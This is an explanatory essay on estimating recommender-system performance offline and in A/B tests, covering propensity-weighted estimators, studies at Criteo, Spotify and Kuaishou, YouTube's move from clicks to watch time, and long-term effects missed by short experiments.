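An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for a single log. Suppose that, by chance, the old system had shown Q to 14 users instead of 10, and 7 had clicked. Inverse propensity scoring would give 7/0.1 = 70 clicks per 100 users, even though half of those who saw Q clicked it, as before. With logs of 100 users, the standard error of the estimate for "always Q" is about 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points if Q were shown to 100 live users.

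The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users:

estimate = Σ w × r ÷ Σ w

In the unlucky log, it gives 70/140 = 50%. It has lower variance but a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses the log to correct it:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [ predicted reward under the new system + w × (r − predicted reward for the item shown) ]

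Suppose a model predicts that 40% of users will click Q. In the unlucky log, that would mean 5.6 clicks from 14 users, but 7 clicked. The extra 1.4 clicks, each with a weight of 10, raise the estimate by 14 percentage points to 54%. The estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

The doubly robust estimate has lower variance than the plain one only if the predictions are good. In online advertising, perhaps one recommendation in a thousand gets a click. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, point out that a model can correctly predict a 0.001 chance of a click and still explain almost none of the variation in which recommendations get clicked. The doubly robust estimate is then about as noisy as the plain one.

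Many teams therefore cap the weights. With a cap of 5, the estimate for "always Q" in the original log falls from 50% to 25%. With a cap of 2, it falls to 10%, below the 20% for "always P". Capping reduces the weight of items the old system rarely showed, so a low cap brings exposure bias back.

### Validation at Criteo and Spotify

Gilotte and colleagues tested these estimators at Criteo, an advertising company that recommends products in online banners. They used 39 past A/B tests, which covered a few hundred billion recommendations. For each test, they used the control group's log to estimate how much the new system would change a click-based business metric, then compared the estimate with the change the A/B test measured.

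They left out the uncapped estimators, whose confidence intervals were too wide to support any decision. Capping reduced the variance but introduced bias. In one A/B test that they examined closely, the cap had to be below about 100 for the variance to be small enough to detect a 1% change, but above 10²³ to guarantee an equally small bias. They set it at 100 and looked for ways to correct the bias.

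| Estimator, with weights capped at 100 | Correlation with the live change | Share of real improvements it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Capped only | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 64% |
| Capped and self-normalised | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 33% |
| Self-normalised within groups of similar cases | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 28% |
| Self-normalised for each case | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 16% |

Their example shows why normalising within groups helps. Registered customers make up 10% of all customers and are worth 10 each, while the rest are worth 1 each, so the average is 1.9. A new system raises the value of registered customers to 12 and changes nothing else, so the true average rises to 2.1. But the new system's choices for registered customers differ more from the old system's, so the cap removes 30% of their weight and none of anyone else's. Normalising over all customers together then gives an estimate of 1.8, which makes a real improvement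 look like a loss. Normalising each group separately avoids this error.

A correlation of 0.49 means the best estimates account for about a quarter of the variation in live results. Noise in the live results lowers that figure, so the estimates may be somewhat more accurate than it suggests. Only 56% of the changes that the best estimator marked as improvements were real improvements. That may be acceptable for choosing what to test, since a false alarm leads to just one unnecessary A/B test, while an improvement the estimator misses may never be tested.

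In the summer of 2018, Gruson, Chandar and colleagues tested 12 playlist recommenders live at Spotify, each on about 1% of users, for *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (2019). They measured how often users who saw a playlist streamed at least one of its tracks for 30 seconds. They then estimated this rate for all 12 recommenders from a separate log of 1.34 million impressions, and compared the live and estimated rankings using Kendall's τ.

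With a cap of 100 and no normalisation, τ was 0.33. The estimator ranked the fourth-worst system first and the best one in the middle. Its standard errors were small, so nearly every difference between two systems looked statistically significant. With normalisation and a cap of 100,000, τ rose to 0.64, with 54 of the 66 pairs in the right order, and the estimator ranked the two best systems in the top two places. It still got the sizes of the gains wrong. It estimated that the best system would beat the baseline by 159%, but the live gain was 56%.

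Gruson and colleagues could tell which cap worked because they had the live results. A team without live results would need another way to choose the cap, and could not rely on narrow error bars, since the worst setting had them too. The task was also relatively easy, with only about 200 playlists to choose from besides those the user had recently played.

Spotify also had a log of fully shuffled recommendations, which contain no bias from the old system. The log held only 6,285 sessions because random recommendations make the app worse for users, and the ranking it produced (τ of 0.39) was not distinguishable from chance.

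Comparing two systems on the same log can be more precise than the error of each estimate suggests, because the two estimates share much of their noise. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) applies counterfactual estimators to live experiments and uses the overlap between the two systems' choices to reduce variance.

### Items the old system never showed

Suppose the new system always shows a third item, R, which the old system never showed. Every weight in the log is then zero, so inverse propensity scoring estimates a click rate of 0%, however good R is. The self-normalised estimate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The doubly robust estimate is the model's prediction for R, with no data to correct it.

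This often happens when a team changes the candidate generator, because the new one may pass on items that the old one always left out. Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, proposes choosing between such systems by subtracting a penalty from each estimate:

score = estimated value − λ × average squared weight

The average squared weight is 1.1 for "always P" and 10 for "always Q", and it grows without limit as a propensity approaches zero. With λ at 0.01, Q scores 0.40 and P scores 0.19. With λ at 0.05, Q scores 0 and P scores 0.14. The penalty guards against estimates that rest on very little data, but it also favours whatever the old system already showed. Chapagain tested the method in simulations and on a reconstruction of MovieLens data, but not in a live test.

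In *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026) try to learn about new items from the features those items share with old ones. Their example is thumbnail images for films, which differ in the characters they show and in the size and position of the title. The log may contain thumbnails with a child and thumbnails with a large title, but none with both. Suppose 5% of viewers click a basic thumbnail, a child adds 3 percentage points and a large title adds 2. If the effects add up, 10% should click a thumbnail with both.

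This calculation requires only that the old system sometimes showed each feature, not every combination. But the features' effects may not simply add together, for example if the large title covers the child's face. Kishimoto and colleagues therefore allow some features to interact, and combine the result with a doubly robust estimate for existing items. They report that their method selects new items effectively in synthetic and real-world experiments while keeping overall performance satisfactory. Instead of needing data on each item, the method relies on an assumption about how features combine, which the log can't confirm for combinations nobody has seen.

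### Large catalogues and ranked lists

Every item may have some chance of appearing, but that chance can be too small to be useful. One measure of this problem is the effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², which is roughly the number of live users who would give an equally precise estimate. For "always Q" it is 10 out of 100. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders*, Betlei (2026) found that for individual items in Criteo's production logs it was about 0.3% of the log. At that rate, a million recorded recommendations would give an estimate only as precise as one from about 3,000 live users. Betlei concludes that estimates based on individual items can't be used to make decisions there.

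The usual remedy is to weight groups of similar items instead of individual items. The estimator compares how often the old and new systems show any item from a group, which pools the data on all the group's items. This takes little computation with generative recommenders, which identify each item by a short sequence of codes, from broad to specific, and produce the codes one at a time. Items that share their first codes form a group, and the model's probability of choosing that group is the product of the probabilities of those shared codes.

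Betlei tested grouping on KuaiRand, a Kuaishou dataset in which users saw random videos. Betlei simulated logs of 5,000 recommendations from a catalogue of 7,339 videos. The new system's true click rate was 0.499. Plain inverse propensity scoring on single videos had a typical error of 1.57, about three times the true rate. Self-normalising reduced the error to 0.155, and grouping the videos reduced it further to 0.087. Grouping by ordinary clustering worked as well as grouping by the model's own codes. OffCEM, which adds a reward model to account for differences inside each group, also worked as well. Policy Convolution, which smooths over similar items without fixed groups, did better or worse depending on how much it smoothed.

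The smaller errors did not produce a good ranking of candidate systems. When Betlei ranked 16 simulated variants, grouping raised τ only from 0.15 to 0.18 with 5,000 recommendations and from 0.08 to 0.13 with 1,000, so both rankings were still close to random.

Grouping also hides differences between items in the same group. Suppose an honest story with a 10% click rate shares a group with Q, and the old system showed the honest story 90% of the times it chose that group. The group's average click rate is then 14%. If a new system chose the group equally often but always showed Q, the estimate would stay at 14%, although the true rate would be 50%. So a shift towards misleading headlines within a topic would not change the estimate.

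Smaller groups reduce this bias but bring back the variance. A team can still choose a reasonable size from the log alone. In Betlei's simulations, a rule called SLOPE, which uses only the variance of the estimates, achieved 67% to 81% of the improvement possible with the best choice. The rest is hard to get from the log, because the log lacks the data on individual items needed to measure the bias. Betlei found that a team can instead calibrate the group size on an A/B test it has already run and reuse that size for later candidates. In 65 of 80 simulated cases, the reused size matched the one calibrated on the candidate itself.

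Estimation is much harder for ranked lists. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose and order ten items from a hundred, so the log will almost never contain the exact list that a new system would show. The slate estimator, which Kishimoto and colleagues adapted for their new items, assumes that a list's reward is the sum of contributions from each position. The old system then needs to have shown each item at least occasionally in each position, which is 1,000 combinations. The assumption fails when items affect one another, for example when two reports of the same event appear together and readers open only one. Gruson and colleagues also treated playlists as independent, and suggested that this might explain some of the mismatch with their live results.

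### When nobody recorded the propensities

All these weights depend on knowing the old system's probabilities. Criteo's logs recorded enough about each random choice for Betlei to recover them. A team without such records must estimate the probabilities from the data, and the errors can be large when the old system matched items to users.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are fans of stories like Q. When they see Q, 60% of fans click it, compared with 10% of other users. The old system shows Q to fans 40% of the time and to others 2.5% of the time. The log then contains 80 views and 48 clicks by fans, and 20 views and 2 clicks by others. Overall, Q appears 10% of the time and half of those who see it click, as in the original example.

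A team that used a propensity of 0.1 for every user would estimate a 50% click rate for "always Q". With the right propensities, the estimate is 48/0.4 + 2/0.025 = 200 clicks per 1,000 users, or 20%, which is no better than P. Self-normalising does not correct this error. The doubly robust estimator can, but only if its predictions distinguish fans from other users. Chapagain's guarantee allows for reconstructed propensities by adding the error they cause to the possible loss, but a team cannot directly measure that error if the old system's probabilities are lost.

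### The estimate covers only the recorded reward

If Q is a misleading headline, even a perfect estimate of clicks favours it. The comparisons at Criteo and Spotify have the same limit, because they tested whether an estimate of clicks or 30-second streams matched the live rate, but not whether the extra clicks and streams were good for anyone.

However, the formula works for any logged outcome, so a team can change the reward. Suppose 15 of the 18 people who clicked P read to the end, but only 1 of the 5 who clicked Q did. With finished articles as the reward, "always P" scores 15/0.9, or about 17 per 100 users, and "always Q" scores 1/0.1, or 10. This would catch the misleading headline before launch. Finished articles are still a proxy, and an outcome such as regret usually leaves no entry in the log. The choice of reward matters even more when a team uses counterfactual estimates to train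 a recommender, because training on clicks would steer the recommender toward items like Q.

### When Q wears off

Suppose half of users click Q the first few times they see it, but the rate falls to 10% after repeated disappointments. Under the old system, few people saw Q often enough to learn that it disappoints. After "always Q" launches, everyone sees Q at every visit and the click rate drops to 10%, half of what P would get, while the counterfactual estimate stays at 50%. This time the launch fails even on clicks, because q(x, a) has changed and the second condition of the derivation no longer holds.

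A larger log would make the 50% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. The team could try including each user's history in x, so that the formula distinguishes a tenth view of Q from the first. But if the old system chose Q independently with a probability of 0.1 at each visit, the chance that a user saw it ten times in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The log would almost certainly contain no such user, so the team would again be trying to estimate the effect of something the old system never showed.

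Li and colleagues at Yahoo were testing whether their estimator was accurate, so they could count repeated views as one to remove their effect. A company predicting how many clicks it will get has to include the repeats.

Publishers may also respond to "always Q" by writing more headlines like Q, but the log contains no user responses to those headlines or to a feed full of them. Users' tastes may shift along with their habits, but many recommendation algorithms assume that preferences are fixed, as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) observes.

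### Estimating later outcomes

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, relax the assumption that nothing changes over time. Music listeners, for instance, want different songs at weekends and in different seasons. To estimate a new system's results for a future Saturday, their method applies propensity weights to the Saturdays in the log and counts each one seven times to make up for leaving out the other days. A separate model estimates changes that the calendar does not explain. The researchers report that, in experiments with synthetic and real recommendation data, their estimates were much better than those from existing methods.

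This helps when the future resembles some part of the past. It would capture a fall in clicks every weekend, but it would miss the decline of Q because no day in the log came after months of "always Q". The method accounts for changes that would happen under any recommender, but not for those that the new recommender causes.

Other work estimates long-term outcomes from short-term ones. A common approach assumes surrogacy, which means that once a team knows a user's short-term responses, knowing which item the user saw adds nothing to a forecast of the long-term outcome. Suppose about 60% of people in the old log who clicked came back the next month, compared with 40% of those who did not. Under this assumption, the predicted return rate is 50% for "always Q", which has a 50% click rate, and 44% for "always P".

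But suppose the 60% is an average, and 68% of people who clicked P returned but only 30% of those who clicked Q did. The true return rates would then be about 46% for P and 35% for Q. Surrogacy picks the wrong system because it assumes that people who click Q are as likely to return as people who click P. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) cites a similar problem in health apps, where frequent reminders may increase physical activity for a while but later reduce it or make people drop out.

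Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, start from the case of clickbait and relax this assumption. They split the expected long-term reward into two parts:

q(x, a, s) = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s)

The term s stands for the short-term responses, such as clicks and likes. The part g is what those responses predict on their own, and h is the additional effect of the item. Surrogacy is the assumption that h is zero. The new method estimates g by weighting the log by how likely each set of short-term responses is under the two systems. Those weights vary less than weights for individual items, so the estimate is less noisy. A model trained on the log estimates h, which in the headline example would include the lower value of a click on Q. The overall estimate is unbiased if surrogacy holds, or if the model correctly predicts the differences between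 items for users with the same short-term responses.

Saito and colleagues tested the method on a music-streaming service in May 2023. About four million users received recommendations from one of three systems for three weeks. The researchers estimated streams in the third week from older logs and first-week responses, and compared the estimates with the full experiment's results. Mean squared error was 9% to 15% higher for the doubly robust estimator than for the new method, and 11% to 19% higher for the surrogacy-based method. The improvement was consistent across the three systems but modest, and three weeks is short for a long-term outcome.

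The method could therefore detect a headline that makes people less likely to return, if the old log recorded who came back. It would not predict the fall in Q's click rate to 10%, because it assumes that people respond to an item the same way after the launch as they did in the old log. To observe that fall, a team has to show Q repeatedly to a random group of users and keep measuring long enough for them to stop clicking.

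## 2012 to 2022: YouTube replaces clicks with watch time

In 2011 YouTube carried many videos that worked like the misleading headline Q. Its recommender optimised for clicks and views. A YouTube employee quoted by Social Media Today later said this could encourage sensational titles and thumbnails that left viewers unsatisfied. Cristos Goodrow, who led engineering on the recommender, gave an example in a 2021 post for YouTube. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks a video that seems to show the match, but finds a person in a bedroom talking about it. The next recommendation is another fan talking. The viewer keeps clicking until a video shows the tennis.

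If that takes four clicks, YouTube records four views. A recommender that put the footage first would have recorded one.

### Fewer views, longer viewing

*OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* recounts how Goodrow argued for six months that YouTube should measure success by watch time. He reasoned that longer viewing meant a more satisfied audience, which would attract advertisers and creators. YouTube made this change for suggested videos in March 2012 and announced it for search that October. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), views fell by about 20% in one day.

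In an August 2012 post, YouTube explained that its old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, even if viewers then abandoned them. The new system favoured videos that lengthened a viewer's whole visit, including the time spent on later videos. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, and said it would also earn creators more money.

Accounts of what happened to total viewing time conflict. YouTube said it rose immediately and kept rising. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time on the site had fallen along with views, while the average view had lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. That is a 17% increase, and offsetting the 20% drop in views would take 25%. But the drop in views was measured over a single day, so the two figures can't be combined precisely. YouTube had the full logs,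 but its post did not compare total viewing time before and after the change.

Viewing did grow later, from the 4 billion hours a month that YouTube reported in 2012 to the billion hours a day that Goodrow announced in *You know what's cool?*. The site was also gaining users, so not all of the growth came from the new ranking.

### What the clicks could not show

Testing a model on held-out clicks could not have revealed the problem, because viewers fooled by a thumbnail did click it, and a model that predicted those clicks was correct. If YouTube had judged A/B tests by views, it would have approved the misleading videos and rejected the switch to watch time, which cut views by a fifth.

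A record of what people did after clicking would have exposed it. Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times:

| | Misleading thumbnail | Match highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Average viewing time per click | 10 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Total viewing time | 1,000 seconds | 12,000 seconds |
| Viewing time per impression | 1 second | 12 seconds |

The misleading video gets 2.5 times as many clicks as the other video but only one-twelfth of the viewing time. A run of short views on one subject, like the tennis fan's, would be another warning sign. A site can log all of this without asking viewers anything, so a team could have caught the problem offline by choosing a different label.

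This meets the definition of objective gaming. YouTube treated a click as a sign that the viewer would be satisfied, and the system collected clicks on videos that people quickly abandoned. Uploaders caused much of this by designing the thumbnails, and the ranker then promoted whichever ones drew clicks. The evidence is incomplete, however, because YouTube showed that clicks were a flawed proxy for satisfaction mainly by citing watch time, which is another proxy. Its accounts of the change give no survey results from before and after.

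### How the 2016 model predicts watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes the system YouTube later built around watch time. One neural network selects candidate videos and another ranks them. The ranking network uses a modified form of logistic regression, which normally predicts the probability of a yes-or-no event such as a click.

The modification is in how much each training example counts. An impression that the viewer clicked counts in proportion to the time they watched, while an unclicked impression has a weight of 1. Take N similar impressions, of which k led to clicks, with viewing times T₁ to Tₖ. Training looks for the probability p that minimises the weighted loss:

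loss = −Σ Tᵢ × log p − (N − k) × log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p) = Σ Tᵢ ÷ (N − k)

Dividing the top and bottom by N turns this into:

odds = E[T] ÷ (1 − P)

Here E[T] is the average viewing time per impression, counting unclicked impressions as zero, and P is the click rate. When few impressions lead to clicks, 1 − P is close to 1, so the odds are close to E[T]. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* gives a longer derivation. In the Wimbledon example, the odds for the misleading video are 1,000/900, or about 1.1, and its true average is 1 second. The odds for the highlights are 12,000/960, or 12.5, and their true average is 12 seconds. If half of all impressions led to clicks, the odds would be double the true average.

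YouTube's engineers used offline metrics to guide development but made final decisions with A/B tests, since the two did not always agree. Covington and colleagues found that the choice of what to predict had a large effect on live results and was very hard to evaluate offline. For example, a model that knows a user has just searched for Taylor Swift can predict the next video well by repeating the search results, but those results made very poor homepage recommendations. The engineers therefore withheld the order of past searches from the model, even though that information would have helped it on the offline task.

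YouTube already had likes and surveys in 2016, but its engineers trained the candidate network on completed views because these were orders of magnitude more plentiful. They acknowledged that they rarely learned whether a viewer was satisfied. The live measures they named were click rate, watch time and other forms of engagement, none of which would show whether a viewer regretted watching.

### Long videos score well because they are long

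Creators began adapting to watch time within months. In its August 2012 post, YouTube said that some were padding their videos to collect more minutes, while others were shortening them so that viewers would finish a larger share. It warned both groups that this might backfire, since a padded video can lose its audience. But padding can also increase watch time. Todd Beaupré, a YouTube director quoted by PPC Land, described viewers who keep watching for a payoff that never comes.

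A video's length affects its watch time even if creators don't pad their videos. Suppose a viewer watches all 60 seconds of a comedy sketch and would happily see another. She then stops watching a dull ten-minute video after 90 seconds. The dull video ranks higher on watch time, although she skipped 85% of it.

Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) call this problem duration bias in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*. In more than 20 billion views on Kuaishou, typical viewing time rose with video length, and the app's impressions shifted towards longer videos over 11 months. The researchers attribute the shift to the goal of raising watch time, amplified by a feedback loop in which long videos get more exposure and so supply more of the next model's training data. YouTube's weighting also gives each long view extra influence. The trend fits that explanation,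 but there was no comparison group, so longer uploads or changing tastes could also have contributed.

Their correction, D2Q, works in four steps:

1. Sort the views in the log by video length and divide them into equal groups.
2. Within each group, replace each viewing time with its percentile.
3. Train one model on all the groups to predict the percentile.
4. For a new video, convert the predicted percentile back into seconds, using the viewing times in its group.

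Suppose the 60-second view of the sketch is longer than 90% of views in its group, while the 90-second view of the dull video is longer than only 40% of views in its group. The model then learns from labels of 0.9 for the sketch and 0.4 for the dull video. But the last step converts these back into 60 and 90 seconds, so the dull video ranks higher again. Zhan and colleagues do this on purpose, because they regard the direct effect of length on viewing time as natural. D2Q stops long views from dominating the training, which makes predictions for short videos more accurate, but the goal is still watch time. A platform that wanted to favour the sketch could rank by percentile instead.

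On Kuaishou, D2Q improved both offline predictions and live watch time, as its designers intended. Offline, it correctly ordered about 71.5% of pairs of views by viewing time, compared with 69.4% for a version of YouTube's method and 68.4% for a model that predicted viewing time directly. In a 24-hour live test with 5% of users in each group, a refined version of D2Q raised watch time by 0.746% over the direct model, compared with 0.184% for YouTube's method. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not clearly change under D2Q. One day is too short to show whether creators would respond or viewers would tire of the recommendations.

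YouTube's method also had by far the largest average error offline, 65.7 against 28.2 for the direct model, yet it did better live. The derivation suggests this is because the method inflated its estimates but could still put videos in the right order, which determines which ones people see. Kuaishou plays each video full-screen without a click, so the researchers counted the longest 40% of views as positives. With P at 0.4, dividing by 1 − P inflates the estimates by up to two-thirds. Researchers were still proposing corrections for watch-time prediction four years later, as in *DADF* (2026).

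### Surveys and the 2019 ranker

Goodrow wrote in 2021 that not all watch time is equal, giving the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To account for this, YouTube measures "valued watchtime" by asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counting only the time spent on videos rated four or five. Because few people respond, a model predicts the ratings everyone else would give, and YouTube checks its predictions against survey responses held back from training.

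That check covers only the kind of viewers who answer the survey. Suppose 60 of every 100 viewers are satisfied, and 10% of the satisfied viewers answer but only 5% of the others do. The survey then collects six good ratings and two bad ones, so 75% of the ratings are good although only 60% of viewers are satisfied. The held-back answers have the same bias, so the model would still pass the check.

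*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranker that predicts both engagement, including clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction, including likes, dismissals and ratings. The ranker combines these predictions by weighted multiplication. Engineers set the weights by hand, and so decide how much satisfaction counts relative to viewing time. The paper does not give the weights.

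Predicting such different behaviours with one network can make each prediction worse. The engineers therefore divided part of the network into "experts" and combined them differently for each prediction. In live tests, the version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and a survey-based satisfaction score by 3.07%, compared with a smaller conventional network. A conventional network as large as the eight-expert version gained 0.1% and 1.89%, so size alone accounted for much of the gain in satisfaction. Both measures rose in every version, which is some evidence that better predictions can increase time spent without reducing satisfaction.

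The engineers also corrected for position, since people tend to click whatever is near the top of a list. A small side network learned the effect of position during training, and the engineers left position out when the system ranked new videos. Engagement rose by 0.24%, but the paper reports no satisfaction result for this change.

Zhao and colleagues often found that offline and live metrics disagreed, and they preferred simpler models partly for that reason. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system deployed on YouTube that aims for long-term satisfaction by learning how to combine predictions of short-term behaviour.

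### Videos that satisfy viewers and misinform them

Surveys cannot catch every fault either, because, as Goodrow pointed out, a video claiming the Earth is flat may leave someone very satisfied. In January 2019, YouTube said it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules, which it called "borderline", or that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by promoting phony miracle cures. It expected this to affect less than 1% of the videos on the site. Human evaluators judge a sample of videos using public guidelines, and YouTube uses a model trained on their judgements to find similar videos. This policy overrides the engagement and satisfaction scores instead of trying to improve them.

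That December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that more than 30 changes had cut US watch time of borderline content by an average of 70%. The figure covers only viewing from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. If such recommendations accounted for half of all borderline viewing and nothing else changed, the total would have fallen by 35%. A Washington Post report carried by the South China Morning Post noted that YouTube had not released the underlying amounts.

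YouTube denies that borderline videos were good for engagement. Goodrow wrote that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. But an average across all viewers is weak evidence about a recommender that picks videos for each person, since a few people may spend hours on videos that most ignore. His stronger evidence is that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. In that case, the ranker had been promoting videos that reduced watch time, its own target, over a longer period.

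### Was watch time gamed too?

YouTube says that watch time improved on clicks, and that it accepted the loss of views to give viewers more value. The Wimbledon example supports the first claim, because a misleading thumbnail rarely keeps anyone watching for long. The second claim is harder to judge, because giving up a fifth of views was a risk for a company that had measured its success by them, but longer viewing also sells advertising. By 2019 YouTube no longer presented watch time as enough. When Fortune (2019) asked about its newer metrics, a spokeswoman said that YouTube used many, and the company would not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

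The case that watch time was gamed is weaker than the case that clicks were. Padding, the extra credit for long videos and Goodrow's late nights all show how viewing time can rise without any gain to the viewer, but not how often this happened on YouTube or that satisfaction fell as watch time rose. To find out, YouTube would have to randomly assign users to recommendations ranked either by watch time alone or by watch time and predicted satisfaction, then survey both groups for months, including people who had started to watch less. Its engineers have had the tools for such a test since at least 2019, but the company's published accounts do not include one.

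## 2012 to 2026: what live A/B tests also missed

YouTube's misleading thumbnails would have won an A/B test judged by views. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a more extreme case at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which ranks web pages much as a recommender ranks videos. During a test, a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%.

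People who got poor results had to search again, and they clicked more ads because the ads looked more relevant beside bad results. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, and in a short test the bug appeared to improve both. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

### Queries per session and sessions per user

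They break down the number of distinct queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions ÷ users) × (queries ÷ sessions)

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenters decide how many users are in each group, so a new ranker can only change the other two factors, sessions per user and queries per session. More sessions per user is a good sign, because satisfied people come back. Queries per session is harder to interpret, because a rise may mean that people are struggling, and a fall may mean that they found the answer sooner or gave up.

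With invented numbers, the bug might look like this:

| | Normal results | Results with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | 10 | 9.5 |
| Queries per session | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Queries per user | 20 | 22.8 |

Queries per user rise by 14% even though people come back 5% less often. Kohavi and colleagues do not give the actual change in sessions. They made sessions per user a key part of how Bing judges experiments, and advised against judging experiments by revenue unless a team also checks that measures like sessions per user have not fallen.

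That advice is sound, but people may take longer than a test lasts to abandon a search engine. Running a test longer does not always help, because the confidence intervals for several of Bing's key metrics did not narrow with time. Bing's engineers could recognise the bug because the results were plainly bad. If a trained ranker made results slightly worse in the same way, a team that judged it by queries and revenue would probably launch it.

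### Effects that take months to appear

Companies usually run a launch test for one or two weeks, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Google's search-advertising team studied a change that takes longer, which it calls ads blindness. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads in general.

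Suppose a results page shows two ads and gets 10 ad clicks per 100 views. Adding a third ad raises this to 13.5. Over the following months, users become 30% less willing to click ads, and the figure falls to 9.45, below where it started. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), the team reports that such changes roughly follow an exponential curve:

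change after d days = final change × (1 − e^(−d/τ))

Here τ sets the speed of learning. If τ were 60 days, only about 21% of the decline would happen in the first two weeks. The page would still get 12.7 clicks per 100 views at that point, and the third ad would look like a success.

Running the same test for longer does not solve the problem by itself, because the immediate effect of a third ad also varies with the season and other changes to the site, sometimes by more than the slow effect. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a period after the test in which both groups saw the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what users had learned during the test.

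This gives no answer until the test is over, so they also showed the new ads to a second group, redrawn every day from a large pool of users who normally saw the old ads. On any day, the original test group and the daily group saw the same page, but only the original group had months of experience with it. In the example, the daily group would click 13.5 times per 100 views and the original group 9.45, and the difference is the 30% decline due to experience.

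*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before, measured by the relevance of each ad and the quality of the page it led to. Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, and the paper reports that this was good for both users and the business.

The method tracks cookies, the identifiers that sites store in browsers, so it only follows people who keep theirs for months. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that a bias in who keeps cookies would be unlikely to correlate so well with ad quality. That is reasonable, but their model of long-term effects is based on few data points because each one required a study of about three months.

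*Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes Facebook's account of an experiment in which some users received only a few, highly relevant notifications. These users visited Facebook less at first, but the team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use it more, and kept the experiment going for a year. Usage slowly recovered and ended up higher than in the group that received the usual notifications. A team that judged the change by visits after two weeks would have rejected it. The account gives no figures for the initial drop or the later gain.

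Instagram used a model that chose notifications by their predicted click rate. Meta (2022) replaced it with one that chose them by whether they would change what people did, and Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. Some people who click a notification would have opened the app anyway, just as many readers of swissinfo.ch would have opened the lead story without a recommendation.

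Cunningham and colleagues describe two more reversals. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranker with fewer penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks but later rose.

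Reversals like these are memorable, so they are more likely to reach the public. Cunningham, an economist at the Integrity Institute, writes in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that many ranking changes move short-run and long-run measures in the same direction. A two-week test result is therefore useful evidence, but least reliable for changes that get clicks by disappointing or interrupting people.

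### Creators that both groups share

Hohnhold and colleagues also mention that a test on users cannot measure how advertisers or publishers respond. This is the interference caused by a shared supply.

Users of a hypothetical news app read for 20 minutes a day. A new ranker promotes headlines like Q and adds one minute of reading. If every user had this ranker, publishers would write so many of these headlines that reading would fall by three minutes. If half the users had it, publishers would shift half as far toward such headlines.

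| | Minutes with old ranker | Minutes with new ranker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on half the users | 18.5 | 19.5 | +1 |
| Everyone on one ranker | 20 | 18 | −2 |

The test shows a gain of one minute, but the full launch reduces reading time by two minutes. A test on 1% of users would show the same gain, because publishers would barely react. In the larger test, the control group's reading time falls from 20 minutes to 18.5, but the team could easily blame the season or a slow news month. The numbers are invented, but publishers did adapt in this way after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018.

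Competition between creators can also distort a test. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, studied Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform where creators pay to have videos promoted. To test a new promotion algorithm, the platform normally applies it to a random half of creators and compares the two halves. The new algorithm gave its videos higher scores, and they took 56% of the views. If viewers responded equally to all videos, creators in the new group would appear to gain 27% more engagement than the others (56 ÷ 44). But giving every creator the new algorithm would then add no engagement, because they would be competing for the same number of views.

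For eight days in 2024, the researchers also ran two separate copies of the market. In each, one group of viewers saw only one group of creators, and every creator had the same algorithm. They compared these results with those of the normal test on three confidential measures of engagement:

| Measure | Normal test on creators | Separate markets |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gain | No clear effect |
| Second | Gain | Loss |
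| Third | Gain | Gain |

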